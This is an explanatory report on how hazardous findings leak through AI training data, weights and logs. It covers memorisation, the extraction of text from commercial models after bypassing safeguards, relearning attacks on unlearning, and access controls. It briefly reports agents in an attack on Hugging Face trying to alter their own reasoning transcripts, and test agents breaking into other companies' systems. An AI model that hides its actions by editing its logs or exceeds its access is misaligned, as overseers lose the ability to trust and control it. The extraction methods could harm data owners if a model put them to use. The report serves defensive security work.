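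A model can also output something that was in its training data without having memorised it. Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025), in *How much do language models memorize?*, give the example of a model that correctly works out 2 to the power of 100. It may have seen the answer in training, or it may be able to do the multiplication. They call the second ability *generalisation*, and they measure memorisation by comparing the trained model with a reference model that represents general knowledge of the subject. If the trained model gives an example *x* a higher probability than the reference model does, then

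$$\text{memorised bits} = \log_2 \frac{p_{\text{trained}}(x)}{p_{\text{reference}}(x)}$$

Suppose a model that has never seen a poisonous compound would write its structure once in about a trillion (2⁴⁰) attempts, and a model fine-tuned on the compound would write it once in 1,024 (2¹⁰). The fine-tuned model is 2³⁰ times as likely to write the structure, so it has memorised 30 bits of it. If it were no more likely to write the structure than the first model, it would have memorised zero bits.

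The same numbers show how hard the compound would be to extract. After 1,000 attempts on the fine-tuned model, the chance that the structure has appeared at least once is

$$1 - \left(1 - \tfrac{1}{1024}\right)^{1000} \approx 62\%$$

A thief could make 1,000 attempts in minutes, but would then have up to 1,000 different molecules and need some way to tell which one mattered, such as a toxicity model. With the company's own table, the thief could tell from a single column.

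If the reference model also writes the structure fairly often, most of the hazard is skill, as it was with MegaSyn and VX.

### How much a model can hold

Morris and colleagues measured memory separately from skill by training small models on random strings, which have no pattern to learn. The models had between 100,000 and 20 million weights, or *parameters*, and trained for a million steps. As the researchers added more strings, the amount each model memorised rose and then levelled off at about 3.6 bits per parameter. Doubling the precision of each weight raised the figure only from 3.51 to 3.83.

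For a model with 10 million parameters, this gives

$$10{,}000{,}000 \times 3.6 = 36{,}000{,}000 \text{ bits}$$

A laboratory protocol of 3,000 characters, or roughly 500 words, takes up 24,000 bits at 8 bits per character. The model could then hold

$$\frac{36{,}000{,}000}{24{,}000} = 1{,}500 \text{ protocols}$$

Allen-Zhu and Li earlier estimated about 2 bits per parameter, in which case the figure would be about 830 protocols. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (2026) treats 2 to 4 bits per parameter as the plausible range.

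Morris and colleagues observed the upper limit of 3.6 bits in particular models under ideal conditions, and a better training method might raise it a little. The figure measures capacity rather than recall, so a model with room for 1,500 protocols may have memorised none of them, or may hold fragments that no prompt can retrieve.

With ordinary text, the models memorised individual passages until they reached their storage capacity, then began to replace those memories with general patterns. When the training set was very small, the researchers could extract every passage they tested by supplying its first 32 tokens. Models trained on a very large set without duplicates completed unseen passages about as often as passages from their training data, so their correct completions came from the general patterns they had learned.

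Fine-tuning sets are usually nearer the small end. A table of 100,000 molecules, written in 60 characters each, contains 48 million bits. At 3.6 bits per parameter, a model with four billion parameters, like the one the Athanor agents trained, could hold 14.4 billion bits, about 300 times as much. The comparison is rough, because original training has already used much of such a model's capacity, while Morris and colleagues trained theirs from scratch. Even so, a company can't assume that its table is too big for the model to memorize.

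### Text recovered from trained models

Researchers usually test for extraction by giving a model 50 tokens of a known training text and checking whether it continues with the next 50 exactly. A match of that length, about 37 words, is very unlikely to occur by chance.

*Extracting books from production language models* (Ahmed, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) applies a similarly strict standard to long passages recovered from four commercial models in August and September 2025. The researchers extracted 95.8% of the first Harry Potter book almost word for word from Claude 3.7 Sonnet, 76.8% from Gemini 2.5 Pro, 70.3% from Grok 3 and 4.0% from GPT-4.1. They had to bypass safeguards on Claude and GPT-4.1, but not on the other two. The settings differed between models, so the figures can't be used to rank them.

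These cases were favourable to extraction because the researchers mostly chose books that an open model was already known to have memorised. Even so, most of their experiments on eleven copyrighted books recovered 10% or less. A famous novel also appears on the internet many times, in whole and in quotations, whereas a row in a company's database may appear in training only once.

The data that developers add late in training more closely resemble a research project's files. In *Extracting alignment data in open models*, Barbero, Gu and colleagues (2025) studied OLMo 2 and Open-Reasoner-Zero, two model families with public training data. The models readily produced text very close to their late training examples. The researchers then trained another model on this extracted text, and it recovered a meaningful part of the original model's performance.

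Barbero and colleagues used embeddings to compare recovered text with the training data by meaning. They estimate that counting only near-exact matches would have missed at least nine-tenths of the matches they found. One recovered maths question had the right numbers and the right answer, but its four wrong options differed from those in the training data. A copy that close might be all a reader needs for a laboratory method, but it might be useless for a molecule, since one wrong atom makes a different compound.

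Further training can also make a model reproduce memorized material that it does not normally output. *Alignment Whack-a-Mole* (2026) describes fine-tuning three leading models on some of an author's books and then testing them on a book left out of the fine-tuning. It reports that a model could reproduce up to 85–90% of such a book.

Cooper, who co-wrote the study of commercial models, rejects that figure. It counts any match of five words in a row, which often happens by chance. The prompts contained detailed summaries of the passages, which could reveal some of the wording. The researchers also made 100 attempts at each passage, producing about 100 times as much text as the book contains. The paper lacks the control experiments that would show how many matches were accidental. Cooper does accept the longest matches, which run to hundreds of words, and agrees that fine-tuning can expose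 text a model memorised earlier.

Anyone testing a drug-design model for leaks of its training data needs the kind of control that Cooper asks for. If the model outputs the poisonous compound, that is weak evidence of a leak until the tester has tried the same prompts on a model trained without that compound.

### What the weights reveal about the training subject

A copy of the weights may reveal the subject of the training data even if no one can extract a single row of it. *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (2025) compares models before and after fine-tuning on one narrow subject. The researchers gave both versions the same unrelated web text and recorded their *activations*, the numbers a model calculates internally as it reads. The average difference over the first five tokens corresponded to words related to the subject, such as "culinary" for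 a model trained on false facts about baking.

The study covered 33 fine-tuned models with between 1 billion and 32 billion parameters. An AI agent that could see the differences was more than twice as good at identifying the broad purpose of the fine-tuning as agents that could only chat with the models, and over 30 times better at identifying specific details. Mixing unrelated text into the training data mostly removed the trace, but sometimes the model learned its intended subject less well.

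Other researchers work from the weights alone. *Approximating Language Model Training Data from Weights* (2025) uses the weights to choose substitute training examples from a large public collection. In some cases, a model trained on the substitutes performed nearly as well as the original. *WARP* (2026) proposes a way to estimate how much of the training data came from each subject, using the weights from before and after fine-tuning.

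None of these methods would recover the structure of the poisonous compound. But a thief could use them to learn that the company had trained a model on toxicity scores, which would be a reason to examine its other files more closely. If the secret is that a certain line of research works, knowing what the model was trained on may be enough to reveal it.

### Models made hazardous on purpose

Researchers have trained models on hazardous material to see how much more dangerous they become. The results are mostly about the models' skill, and the tests leave behind hazardous checkpoints.

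Evo 2 is a model trained on DNA sequences, much as a chatbot is trained on text. Its developers left the genomes of viruses that infect humans, animals, plants and other complex organisms out of the training data, and it performed poorly on tasks involving human viruses. In 2025, Black and colleagues fine-tuned it on sequences from human-infecting viruses. Bloomfield and colleagues, some of whom worked on that experiment, report that the model became better at predicting human virus sequences held out of the fine-tuning data, and at predicting which variants of the virus that causes COVID-19 can escape the immune system.

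The researchers measured the first improvement by *perplexity*. For a sequence of *N* tokens it is

$$\exp\left(-\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \log p(x_i \mid x_1, \dots, x_{i-1})\right)$$

A perplexity of 4 is equivalent to choosing at random among four equally likely options. DNA has four letters, so a model with that score does no better than guessing. The test sequences were new to the model, so the drop in perplexity suggests that it had learned something general about human viruses. However, related viruses share long stretches of DNA, so some of the test sequences may have resembled sequences in its training data. Predicting a sequence is also much less difficult than designing a virus that works.

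Bloomfield and colleagues recommend that such training take place in a *trusted research environment*, a secured computing site where approved users analyse data they cannot take away. The site would also bar users from exporting the weights of any model trained on highly hazardous data, so the weights would fall under the same restrictions as the sequences.

*Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) describes a worst-case test that OpenAI ran before releasing gpt-oss, a pair of models that anyone can download. OpenAI fine-tuned gpt-oss to be as capable as possible in biology and in cyberattacks. For biology, OpenAI gave it web access and trained it on tasks related to creating threats. For cyberattacks, OpenAI trained it on *capture-the-flag* challenges, in which a player breaks into a deliberately flawed system to find a hidden piece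 of text.

The fine-tuned versions still did worse than o3, an OpenAI model available only as a service. In biology, they may have been slightly ahead of other downloadable models. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) reports that the larger model did not reach OpenAI's "High" level of risk in either field, and that the company is not releasing the fine-tuned versions. OpenAI released the originals partly because of this result.

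The company that ran the test had an interest in releasing the model, but it also had better training tools than most attackers have. The test applies only to models from August 2025. Downloadable models have improved a great deal since then, and the same training would probably produce a more dangerous model today.

Both experiments also show why a project's own safety tests belong in its inventory of artifacts. OpenAI had to make a more hazardous model to learn whether the ordinary one was safe to publish. A company that tested its drug-design model by training it to find poisons would also create a more hazardous model.

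### Unlearning

*Unlearning* means changing a trained model so that it no longer shows particular knowledge. Ideally, the changed model would behave exactly like one trained from the start without the unwanted data. *SoK* (Ren, Xing and colleagues, 2025), a survey of the field, divides the methods into those meant to remove knowledge from the weights and those that only stop the model from showing it. It adds that many methods in the first group may in practice only suppress the knowledge.

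The simplest removal method runs training backwards. The program changes the weights so that the unwanted text becomes less likely instead of more likely. On its own this soon damages everything else the model knows, so developers add a second set of texts that the model should keep. The combined loss is

$$L = -L_{\text{forget}} + \alpha L_{\text{retain}}$$

where α sets how much weight the second set gets. Another common method, *representation misdirection* or RMU, scrambles the model's internal calculations when it reads hazardous text and leaves them alone when it reads anything else.

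After either treatment, the model answers questions about the hazardous subject badly, but it could do the same if it still had the knowledge and had only learned not to use it. *Model Unlearning Objectives Vary for Distinct Language Functions* (Atil, Gupta and Passonneau, 2026) scores unlearning by multiplying how much a model appears to have forgotten by how much general knowledge it keeps. This score is useful for comparing side effects, but it can't be used to distinguish a model that has lost the knowledge from one that retains it but doesn't use it.

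### Testing whether the knowledge is gone

Deeb and Roger (2024), in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, set a stricter standard. Suppose a model has unlearned the year in which the World Health Organization was founded, which was 1948. If the knowledge is really gone, the weights should be no different from what they would have been had the year been 1949. In the language of information theory, if *Y* is the fact and *U*(θ) the weights after unlearning, the two should share no information:

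$$I(U(\theta); Y) = 0$$

Nobody can check this directly, so they use *relearning*, the recovery of unlearned knowledge by a little further training:

1. Collect facts that can't be guessed from one another, and make the model unlearn all of them.
2. Split the facts at random into two parts.
3. Retrain the model on the first part.
4. Test it on the second part.

Retraining the model on the first part of the facts can't teach it the second part, because the facts are unrelated to each other. If the model then gets the second part right, those facts must have been in the weights all along.

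Deeb and Roger mostly used the eight-billion-parameter version of Llama 3, a downloadable model from Meta. After unlearning, they retrained it on 628 facts and tested it on 157 others, covering dates of historical events, general knowledge, and hazardous biology and cybersecurity. For every unlearning method they tried, the retrained model recovered at least 88% of its original accuracy on facts from its initial, general training. Harsher unlearning helped little, even when it seriously damaged the rest of the model's knowledge.

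The 88% slightly overstates how much knowledge came back, because the questions were multiple choice and a model can guess. If the original model scored 60% on four-option questions, 88% of that is 52.8%. Guessing alone would give 25%, so the model would still have recovered about 79% of its score above chance.

The result was different for facts the model had learned through fine-tuning, which is how a project's own findings usually get into the weights. Deeb and Roger fine-tuned the model on invented names and birth years, then applied the same unlearning methods. Retraining still brought back most of the facts after RMU, but it recovered less than 35% of the original accuracy after two other methods, one that runs training backwards and one that trains the model on wrong answers. A model that had never seen the birth years could reach 31.2%, so there may have been little left to recover.

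This result is encouraging for a company that wants to remove a few rows from a fine-tuned model, but it comes from one dataset. In another experiment with invented birthdays, Deeb and Roger trained the first half of the model's layers to store the facts and the second half to suppress them. Suppression cut accuracy to 35%, but retraining quickly raised it to 83%. Fine-tuned facts can therefore also survive unlearning if the method only suppresses them.

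### What newer methods achieve

Yang, Kim and colleagues (2025) found in *Erase or Hide?* that common unlearning methods mostly leave alone the parts of a model that produce the unwanted answer, and strengthen other parts that suppress it. Their own method penalises this suppression, so training has to weaken the knowledge itself.

The researchers tested the new method on facts about celebrities, using a three-billion-parameter version of Llama that originally got 92% of them right. After unlearning, every model scored 0%. They then retrained each model on a tenth of the removed facts and tested it on the rest. Accuracy rose to 68% in the model unlearned with the simplest backwards training and to 53% in the one unlearned with RMU, but only to 15% in the one unlearned with the new method.

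Retraining on 1,000 ordinary instructions unrelated to the removed facts also brought some of those facts back. Accuracy rose to between 13% and 33%, depending on the method. A colleague who fine-tunes an unlearned model for an innocent purpose could therefore partly undo the unlearning without knowing it.

*Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks* (Xiao, Xu and colleagues, 2026) reports the best recent results on the split-and-retrain test. When a model processes related texts, its activations vary a lot in a few directions and only slightly in many others. Ordinary unlearning mainly changes the few high-variation directions, which the texts have in common, so retraining on some of the facts easily reverses the change for all of them. The new method changes only the low-variation directions.

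A simplified theory shows why this should help. After *T* steps of retraining, the share of the change that an attacker has reversed along a direction with variance σ² is roughly

$$1 - e^{-c\sigma^2 T}$$

where *c* is a constant. If *c*σ²*T* is 3, the attacker has reversed 95% of the change. Along a direction with a hundredth of the variance, the attacker has reversed only 3%.

Combined with two earlier techniques, the method gave these results on a Llama model with eight billion parameters. The figures are percentages of correct answers:

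| Facts removed | Before unlearning | RMU, then retraining | New combination, then retraining |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hazardous biology | 64.0 | 26.7, then 49.8 | 22.8, then 26.4 |
| Cybersecurity | 57.6 | 28.7, then 54.6 | 25.9, then 31.6 |
| Dates of events | 68.4 | 33.0, then 64.3 | 25.9, then 30.9 |

With four options per question, guessing would also score about 26.4%. The new combination damaged the model's general knowledge much less than RMU did. After the biology unlearning, the model scored 64.5% on a general knowledge test, compared with 65.1% for the original and 45.5% after RMU.

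That is a large advance on 2024, but it doesn't yet justify releasing a model that once contained something very dangerous. Xiao and colleagues tested retraining and acknowledge that other ways of recovering knowledge may need other defences. Their formula implies that an attacker with more computing power can reverse more of the change, although they argue that retraining can't reliably rebuild the small directions, however long it lasts. Deeb and Roger also warn that passing their test doesn't prove the information has gone, because a removal method might hide each fact in a different part of the model.

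All these tests use separate facts with short answers. A skill, such as finding flaws in software, cannot be divided into separate facts, so researchers cannot train a model on half of it and test the model on an unrelated half. Deeb and Roger exclude skills from their method for this reason.

### Leaving the material out from the start

A developer can also filter hazardous material out of the data before training. O'Brien and colleagues tried this for language models in *Deep Ignorance* (2025). Citing that work, *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (2026) describes strict filtering as the hardest safeguard to undo so far. An attacker needs orders of magnitude more fine-tuning to reverse it than to reverse a safeguard added after training.

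A model that never learned something has no hidden knowledge for retraining to uncover, so an attacker has to teach it from the beginning and needs the material to do so. That material was available for Evo 2 because scientists publish the genomes of human viruses, and Black and colleagues were able to put back some of what the developers had left out.

Specialised biological models are also cheap to retrain. One complete fine-tuning run costs about $50 for the protein models in the 2026 study, so even if filtering made an attack 100 times as expensive, it would cost only $5,000. This low cost is an argument for the controls on pathogen data that Bloomfield and colleagues propose.

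Filtering is better suited to a company's private findings. If the liver-drug team keeps its toxicity table out of training and also keeps the table secure, an outsider who obtains the model doesn't have the data needed to teach it about the compound. The team doesn't need to know which rows are dangerous. It can leave out the whole table, or every molecule above a certain toxicity score, though the model would then be worse at avoiding toxic molecules.

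Filtering works less well against a skill that a model can build from harmless material. The Next Web reported in October 2026 that the Chinese company Moonshot had removed cyberattack material from the training of its Kimi K3.1 Pro model, which lowered the model's score on a hacking test from 90.5% to 81%. The previous model had scored 33%, so filtering removed about a sixth of the new model's gain.

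The rest probably came from general ability in programming and reasoning, which Moonshot did not want to remove. A model that can analyze how a program works can often identify how it might fail. But a model is unlikely to produce the location of a particular unpublished flaw unless someone trains it on the record or it finds the flaw again.

### When to discard the model

The surest way to remove a finding from weights is to delete every model trained on it and retrain without it from a checkpoint saved before it entered the data. How much retraining this takes depends mainly on when the finding was added.

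A finding is easiest to remove if the model was trained with LoRA. If the project has stored the small trained addition as a separate file, it can delete that file and keep the original model, which never contained the finding. After ordinary fine-tuning, the project has to go back to the last checkpoint saved before the model was trained on the finding and repeat the later training, which may take hours or days for a small model. If the finding was in the data for the model's first, general training, the project would have to retrain the model from scratch, which Deeb and Roger consider impractical for large language models.

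The team also has to know which checkpoints are clean. In the Athanor campaign, the agents kept building on one another's models, so one agent's bad data could have affected nearly all the later checkpoints. If the team has a complete record of each model's ancestors, it can find the last safe checkpoint. Otherwise, it may have to go back to the model it originally downloaded.

Deleting a contaminated model isn't enough if its descendants survive, because they inherit most of its weights. *Embedding-Space Fingerprinting of LoRA Fine-Tunes* (2026) reports that Horwitz and colleagues recovered a model's original weights from several LoRA versions of it. Models trained on the contaminated model's outputs may also need to be deleted, because, as Barbero and colleagues point out, such training can pass on parts of the original data.

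Many cases don't call for any of this. If only the company can run the model and nobody else can retrain it, unlearning combined with an output filter may be enough, as long as the weights stay secure. If the hazard is a general skill that comes from ordinary data, a retrained model will acquire it again, and the company can only limit who uses the model. If anyone could regenerate the finding from public data in a weekend, removing it from one model makes little difference.

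Discarding the weights and retraining is the only adequate remedy when outsiders have the weights or are likely to get them, and the finding is a specific, dangerous detail that they couldn't easily get elsewhere. Unlearning might work, but no existing test can show that it has, and the company can't correct a failure once copies are circulating, so it has to retrain before any release. If the contaminated weights are already public, retraining doesn't reduce the risk from those copies.

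The sensible course for the liver-drug company would be to remove the compound and its close relatives from the table, fine-tune the original model again, and compare how often the old and new models produce the compound before deleting all five old checkpoints. If both produce it equally often, the old model had not memorised the compound and was producing it through skill. The company needs the compound's structure to make the comparison, so it has to keep at least one copy of it until the test is finished.

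## Who can reach the artifacts

The liver-drug company keeps one copy of the poisonous compound's structure for its tests, and somebody has to decide who may open it. The same decision must be made for every log, table and checkpoint that a project keeps for ordinary reasons. Usually, far more people can open those files than work on the project.

### People and programs with access

| Who | How they get in | What they can typically reach |
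|---|---|---|
| Staff | A company account | Shared drives, databases and chat channels, often for projects they don't work on |
| Contractors | A temporary account, or one at the firm that employs them | Whatever the task needs, and sometimes more |
| Software vendors | A link between their product and the company's systems | Meeting transcripts, messages, prompts sent to monitoring services |
| Cloud hosts | They run the machines | Stored files, and data in memory while a program is using them |
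| Other agents | The account of whoever started them | Shared databases, teammates' notes, message boards |
| Later models | Training on old records | Whatever they memorise from those records |

Agents can also reach the artifacts, though they are easy to overlook. If a chemist who is allowed to read the toxicity table asks an agent to summarise it, the agent can read the table too. If the agent runs on another company's model, that company receives every row the agent puts into a prompt.

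Later models cause a different problem, because a file's permissions do not carry over to a model trained on it. Suppose 12 people may open the candidate table and 300 may use the model trained on it. The other 288 have some chance of extracting the compound by prompting the model. The company could prevent this by giving each model the strictest access restriction that applied to any of its training data.

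Some people can also only send prompts to a model, while others can retrain it or copy its weights. RUSI (2026), a British defence think tank, has published a matrix that maps the kinds of access outsiders may have to leading models to the risks.

### Three ordinary controls

*Least privilege* means each person or program gets only the access the current task requires. *Two-person approval* means nobody can carry out a sensitive action alone. *Access logging* records who opened which file and when.

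A simple calculation shows what the first two can do. Suppose *m* people can open a file, and each has a chance *d* of being willing to steal it in a given year. The chance that at least one of them is willing is

$$1 - (1 - d)^m$$

If *d* is 0.1%, the chance is 18% for 200 people and 1% for ten. With two-person approval, a thief needs a partner, and the chance that at least two of the people are willing is

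$$1 - (1 - d)^m - m\,d\,(1 - d)^{m-1}$$

This probability is 1.7% for 200 people and about one in 22,000 for ten, and the two people would still have to find each other. The value of *d* is invented, and the formula leaves out stolen passwords and colleagues who approve requests without reading them.

The controls suit some artifacts better than others. They work well for weights because most people only need to prompt a model, so few need permission to copy it. A company can also require two signatures each time someone exports a checkpoint. It can restrict individual columns of a dataset. Most chemists on the liver project need to know that a compound failed, but few need the exact structures of the most toxic compounds.

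Access to agent logs is harder to control, because the agents constantly read one another's records and nobody could approve each reading. The company could still require approval for bulk downloads and for changes to the list of people with access. Developers looking for a fault could get access to one trajectory for a few hours, rather than to the whole archive.

Access logs help only if someone reads them and an intruder, which may be an agent, can't change them. In *We can't trust them completely*, Gioino (2026) reports that Sam Manning, a researcher at the think tank GovAI, said the agents in the July attack on Hugging Face had tried to alter their own reasoning transcripts. A project should therefore store its access logs where its agents can't write. It should also limit who can read the logs, since a record of a search for a molecule may include the molecule's structure.

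Software can also look for unusual behaviour without reading any content. Bloomfield and colleagues give two examples, a user who downloads a lot in the week before leaving a job and one who logs in from an unexpected country. This method can detect someone copying a whole database, but copying a single row looks like ordinary work.

### Five levels for pathogen data

A project with thousands of files can't guard them all equally. For pathogens, Bloomfield and colleagues propose sorting data into five *Biosecurity Data Levels*, or BDLs, according to what an AI model could learn from them. The levels have no connection with the biosafety levels of laboratories, despite the similar name. Each level keeps the controls of the one below and adds more:

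| Level | What it covers | Main controls |
|---|---|---|
| BDL-0 | All other biological data, which is the vast majority | None required |
| BDL-1 | Genomes and protein structures that show the general make-up of viruses infecting animals, plants and other complex organisms | Managed access, records of use and stated purpose, download limits |
| BDL-2 | For virus families that could cause pandemics in animals: which hosts they infect, how long they survive outside a host, how they escape detection | Verified identity, physical security keys, watermarks |
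| BDL-3 | For virus families likely to infect humans: how they spread, cause disease and resist immunity or treatment | Approval of the intended use, work inside a secured site |
| BDL-4 | Variants of potential pandemic viruses that spread better, cause worse disease or evade immunity better than known natural strains | Screening in advance, with stricter monitoring inside the site |

A *watermark* here is a hidden identifier. Several three-letter DNA sequences can code for the same building block of a protein, so a supplier can give each user a slightly different version and trace a leaked copy to its source. But editing can erase the watermark. The proposal also includes *honeytokens*, fake entries that trigger an alarm if anyone tries to open them, because no legitimate user should need them. These would work less well in an automated project, because an agent that reads a whole table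 would set off the alarm every time.

For BDL-3 and BDL-4, researchers would work in a trusted research environment, the kind of secured site that Bloomfield and colleagues also recommend for fine-tuning on virus data. It works like this:

1. The site checks the researchers' identity and approves their project, and they sign an agreement on how they will use the data.
2. They send their code to the site. The machines there accept no connections from the internet.
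3. The code runs on the data, and the site records each job.
4. Someone checks the results for private or dangerous content, and only approved results leave.

OpenSAFELY in England and the SAIL Databank's secure platform already handle health records in this way. They show that outsiders can do useful research on data they never hold. But these sites were not designed for training large AI models, which needs far more computing power.

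A checker can see that a table of averages contains no virus sequences, but can't read the weights of a trained model, and a model with billions of parameters has room for an entire dataset. So the weights of models trained on highly hazardous data would have to stay inside the site. Researchers could still use these models there, and the person or program that checks other outputs could also check the models' answers.

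They also suggest that sites store derived features, such as embeddings, instead of raw sequences where possible. This is riskier than it looks, because Elaasar and Lopes could often reconstruct short English passages exactly from the passages' embeddings. Nobody should assume that DNA sequences are safer stored as embeddings until someone has tried the same attack on them.

### A board for new data

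The rules would cover only newly created data. Congress would set up an independent Pathogen Data Board to write the rules, with experts in AI, biology, biosecurity, law and ethics. The lead researcher would classify a project's data before collecting any, and an institutional or regional committee would review the classification by a fixed deadline. The Board would review the most worrying kinds of experiment.

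Bloomfield and colleagues designed these arrangements to address past complaints. NIH committees can take months to decide who may use human genetic data, and researchers have almost no way to appeal. The proposal therefore sets a deadline for decisions and allows appeals to a neutral body. It would also apply to privately funded laboratories, which the July 2026 federal policy mostly leaves to voluntary oversight. If Congress acts slowly, NIH could begin with rules for its own grantees.

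Jassi Pannu, the study's senior author, told Axios for *AI's big biosecurity blind spot* (2026) that legitimate researchers should have access to such data, but that nobody should post them where downloaders can't be tracked. She also said that developers currently have no expert guidance on which data are risky, so some guess and voluntarily leave out viral data.

### Outbreaks, evidence and surprises

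In an epidemic, health officials and vaccine developers need new virus data within days. Bloomfield and colleagues would lift the restrictions for any pathogen that is causing a significant outbreak. This would meet much of the need, but data on a dangerous virus are also most sensitive during an outbreak. Someone must also decide quickly that an outbreak qualifies, because a six-week review would hold back data during the first weeks of a pandemic.

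The levels also assume that a model needs data closely related to a dangerous ability to acquire it, which researchers have barely tested. Two models give this some support: Evo 2 did poorly on human viruses, and ESM3, a protein model, did worse on viruses when its developers left viral proteins out of its training data. But some models predict how well a virus will do from its sequence alone, without the laboratory measurements that put data into BDL-3 or BDL-4. If sequences turn out to be enough, the strictest controls would be on the wrong files. Bloomfield and colleagues call the levels hypotheses and say they would revise them in that case.

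The hardest objection for automated research is that, before an experiment, a researcher can classify only the data it is expected to produce. Sorting by type of data partly helps, because measurements of how a human virus spreads belong in BDL-3 whatever they show. But BDL-4 covers variants already shown to be worse than natural strains, which nobody can know before the measurement, so a project could start in BDL-3 and produce a BDL-4 result overnight. The scheme needs a rule for reclassifying data as they arrive, and an agent producing thousands of results a day would need a program to apply it.

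The scheme would also leave existing genomes public, including those that Black and colleagues used to retrain Evo 2. It assigns no level to the poisonous compound in the liver-drug search because it covers only pathogens.

### Toxin designs held by IBBIS

Some hazardous data are already available only on request. A Microsoft-led study published in *Science* in October 2025 examined the software that DNA suppliers use to spot dangerous orders. The researchers used AI tools to redesign 72 harmful proteins, many of them toxins, and produced more than 70,000 variants on a computer. Some screening programs missed many of these variants. After the developers improved their programs, they caught about 97% of the variants most likely to still work.

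The study left behind a large file of possible toxins and the code that made them. Microsoft gave both to the International Biosecurity and Biosafety Initiative for Science (IBBIS), a non-profit in Geneva, along with an endowment to pay for keeping them. IBBIS sorts the material into tiers, from low-risk summaries to the software itself. Applicants give their name, employer and purpose, and a committee of biosecurity experts reviews each request. Successful applicants sign an agreement that includes a promise of confidentiality. The arrangement also covers how IBBIS can release material that stops being dangerous, and who takes over if IBBIS closes.

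In 2012 the American government could not find a workable way to give the missing details of the bird flu papers only to people who needed them. IBBIS provides one, at least for a single dataset from willing authors. Its control is weaker once someone has the files, because IBBIS then relies only on a signature. A committee of experts also couldn't review requests for the output of every drug-search agent.

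### Searching a list that nobody can read

SecureDNA, a non-profit based in Switzerland, lets suppliers check DNA orders against a list of hazards without showing them the list. A plain list of hashes would be open to the same guessing attack as the hash of a single molecule's structure. SecureDNA uses a secret key, *k*, and divides it among several servers so that no single server has all of it. A check has five steps:

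1. The supplier's software cuts the order into short overlapping pieces.
2. It turns each piece *x* into a number *H*(*x*), and hides that number by raising it to a random power *r*.
3. The key servers together raise the result to the power *k*, without learning what the piece was.
4. The software removes its own random power:

$$\left(H(x)^{rk}\right)^{1/r} = H(x)^k$$

5. It compares the answer with a database that holds *H*(*h*)ᵏ for each hazardous piece *h*.

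SecureDNA screens a DNA order by computing a number from each piece of the order and comparing it with numbers computed from pieces of hazardous sequences. Two numbers match if the pieces are the same, and SecureDNA never sees the customer's order in readable form. Someone who steals the database can't test guesses about its contents without the secret key used to compute the numbers. Users with permission to send queries can still test guesses, so the servers limit how many queries each user may send.

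With this design, a scientist who discovers a hazardous sequence can ask for it to be added to the database, and suppliers worldwide can then block it without learning what it is. Chemical suppliers could in principle do the same with poisonous molecules. But the method compares exact pieces, so it catches only the hazards and variants that someone has put in the database. A curator also has to see a hazard in readable form to add it, which creates at least one more copy to protect.

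### RAND's five levels for weights

For trained models, developers and their critics usually measure security against a scale from RAND, an American research organisation. In *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), Nevo, Karpur and colleagues rate a developer by the strongest attacker it could probably stop. They looked at 38 ways to attack, according to the Institute for Security and Technology's *The Security Level 5 Taskforce*. The budgets below are rough upper limits for one operation:

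| Security level | Should stop | Scale of the attack |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs | One person, a few days, $1,000 |
| SL2 | Professionals looking for an easy target | One person, a few weeks, $10,000 |
| SL3 | Criminal gangs and insiders | Ten people, several months, $1 million |
| SL4 | Most standard operations by leading state agencies | 100 people, a year, $10 million |
| SL5 | Most top-priority operations by the most capable states | 1,000 people, several years, $1 billion |

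*Closing the AI Security Gap* (2026), a commentary on models that companies use internally, puts the leading developers at about SL3. That should be enough to stop a criminal gang but probably not a foreign intelligence service. SL5 is still mostly a goal. Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues published the first detailed standard for it, *SL5 Standard for AI Security*, only in May 2026.

Developers tend to describe their security aims and measures without claiming a RAND level. Google DeepMind's safety framework has recommended levels from roughly SL2 to SL4, depending on what a model can do. Anthropic says it has implemented its own ASL-3 standard, which it designed to stop most attackers from stealing weights. According to *Closing the AI Security Gap*, Anthropic also uses one SL4 measure, allowing only approved programs to run on a machine, but its current security is clearly short of its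 goal for the next year or so.

Anthropic has loosened some of its promises. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* explains that the company used to promise to pause development if it couldn't put the required security in place before a model reached the next capability level. The company now argues that some of those commitments make sense only if competitors match them. Anthropic's current *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in force since July, has a separate section of recommendations for the whole industry. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz reports that these recommendations mention SL4 and call for protection against insiders, including the chief executive.

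### Whether the commitments cover logs and research models

Nearly all of these commitments are about models. The developers' policies compared in METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* share a promise to secure model weights against theft. Anthropic's safety roadmap describes its security goal as preventing the theft, sabotage or manipulation of its models. A well-run company will also protect its logs, but outsiders have no comparable commitment to hold it to.

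Good security for weights may also do little for logs. One important defence limits how much data can leave a network each second. If the limit is one megabyte per second, copying a model of one terabyte takes

$$\frac{1{,}000{,}000 \text{ megabytes}}{1 \text{ megabyte per second}} = 1{,}000{,}000 \text{ seconds} \approx 11.6 \text{ days}$$

This gives the company time to notice a theft of its weights, but a 3,000-character laboratory protocol would get out in three thousandths of a second. A company could therefore reach SL4 for its weights and still leave a single line of a log easy to steal, even though that line might be the most dangerous thing it holds.

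Models made only for research fall partly outside companies' security promises. OpenAI's framework requires extra security during development for any model that has reached, or is expected to reach, its "Critical" level of risk, even if OpenAI never releases it. But a company may never test a small research model's risk level. *Closing the AI Security Gap* lists several kinds of model that need attention, including models without safeguards, models trained to misbehave for study, and models fine-tuned to be as dangerous as possible, as OpenAI did with gpt-oss. It proposes that companies list all such models, check each one automatically, and protect the riskier ones better than their public models. It adds that the list might extend to training data and algorithms. It would be sensible to add agent logs too.

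A thief might prefer a research model to a public one because its safeguards may be off. Alan Chan, a GovAI researcher, told reporters in September that developers often run internal models with safeguards switched off, according to Gioino. OpenAI and Anthropic have both acknowledged doing so in tests during which their agents broke into other companies' systems.

### Mythos Preview and the contractor

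In three incidents in 2026, outsiders and insiders got past these controls. On the day in April that Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, a model that had found thousands of possible software flaws, a handful of people in a private online chat group gained access to it. *A group of users leaked Anthropic's AI model Mythos* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) recounts Bloomberg's report that one of them worked for an Anthropic contractor. The group used that person's access and guessed the model's location from details of Anthropic's past practice, which hackers had taken from Mercor, an AI training services company.

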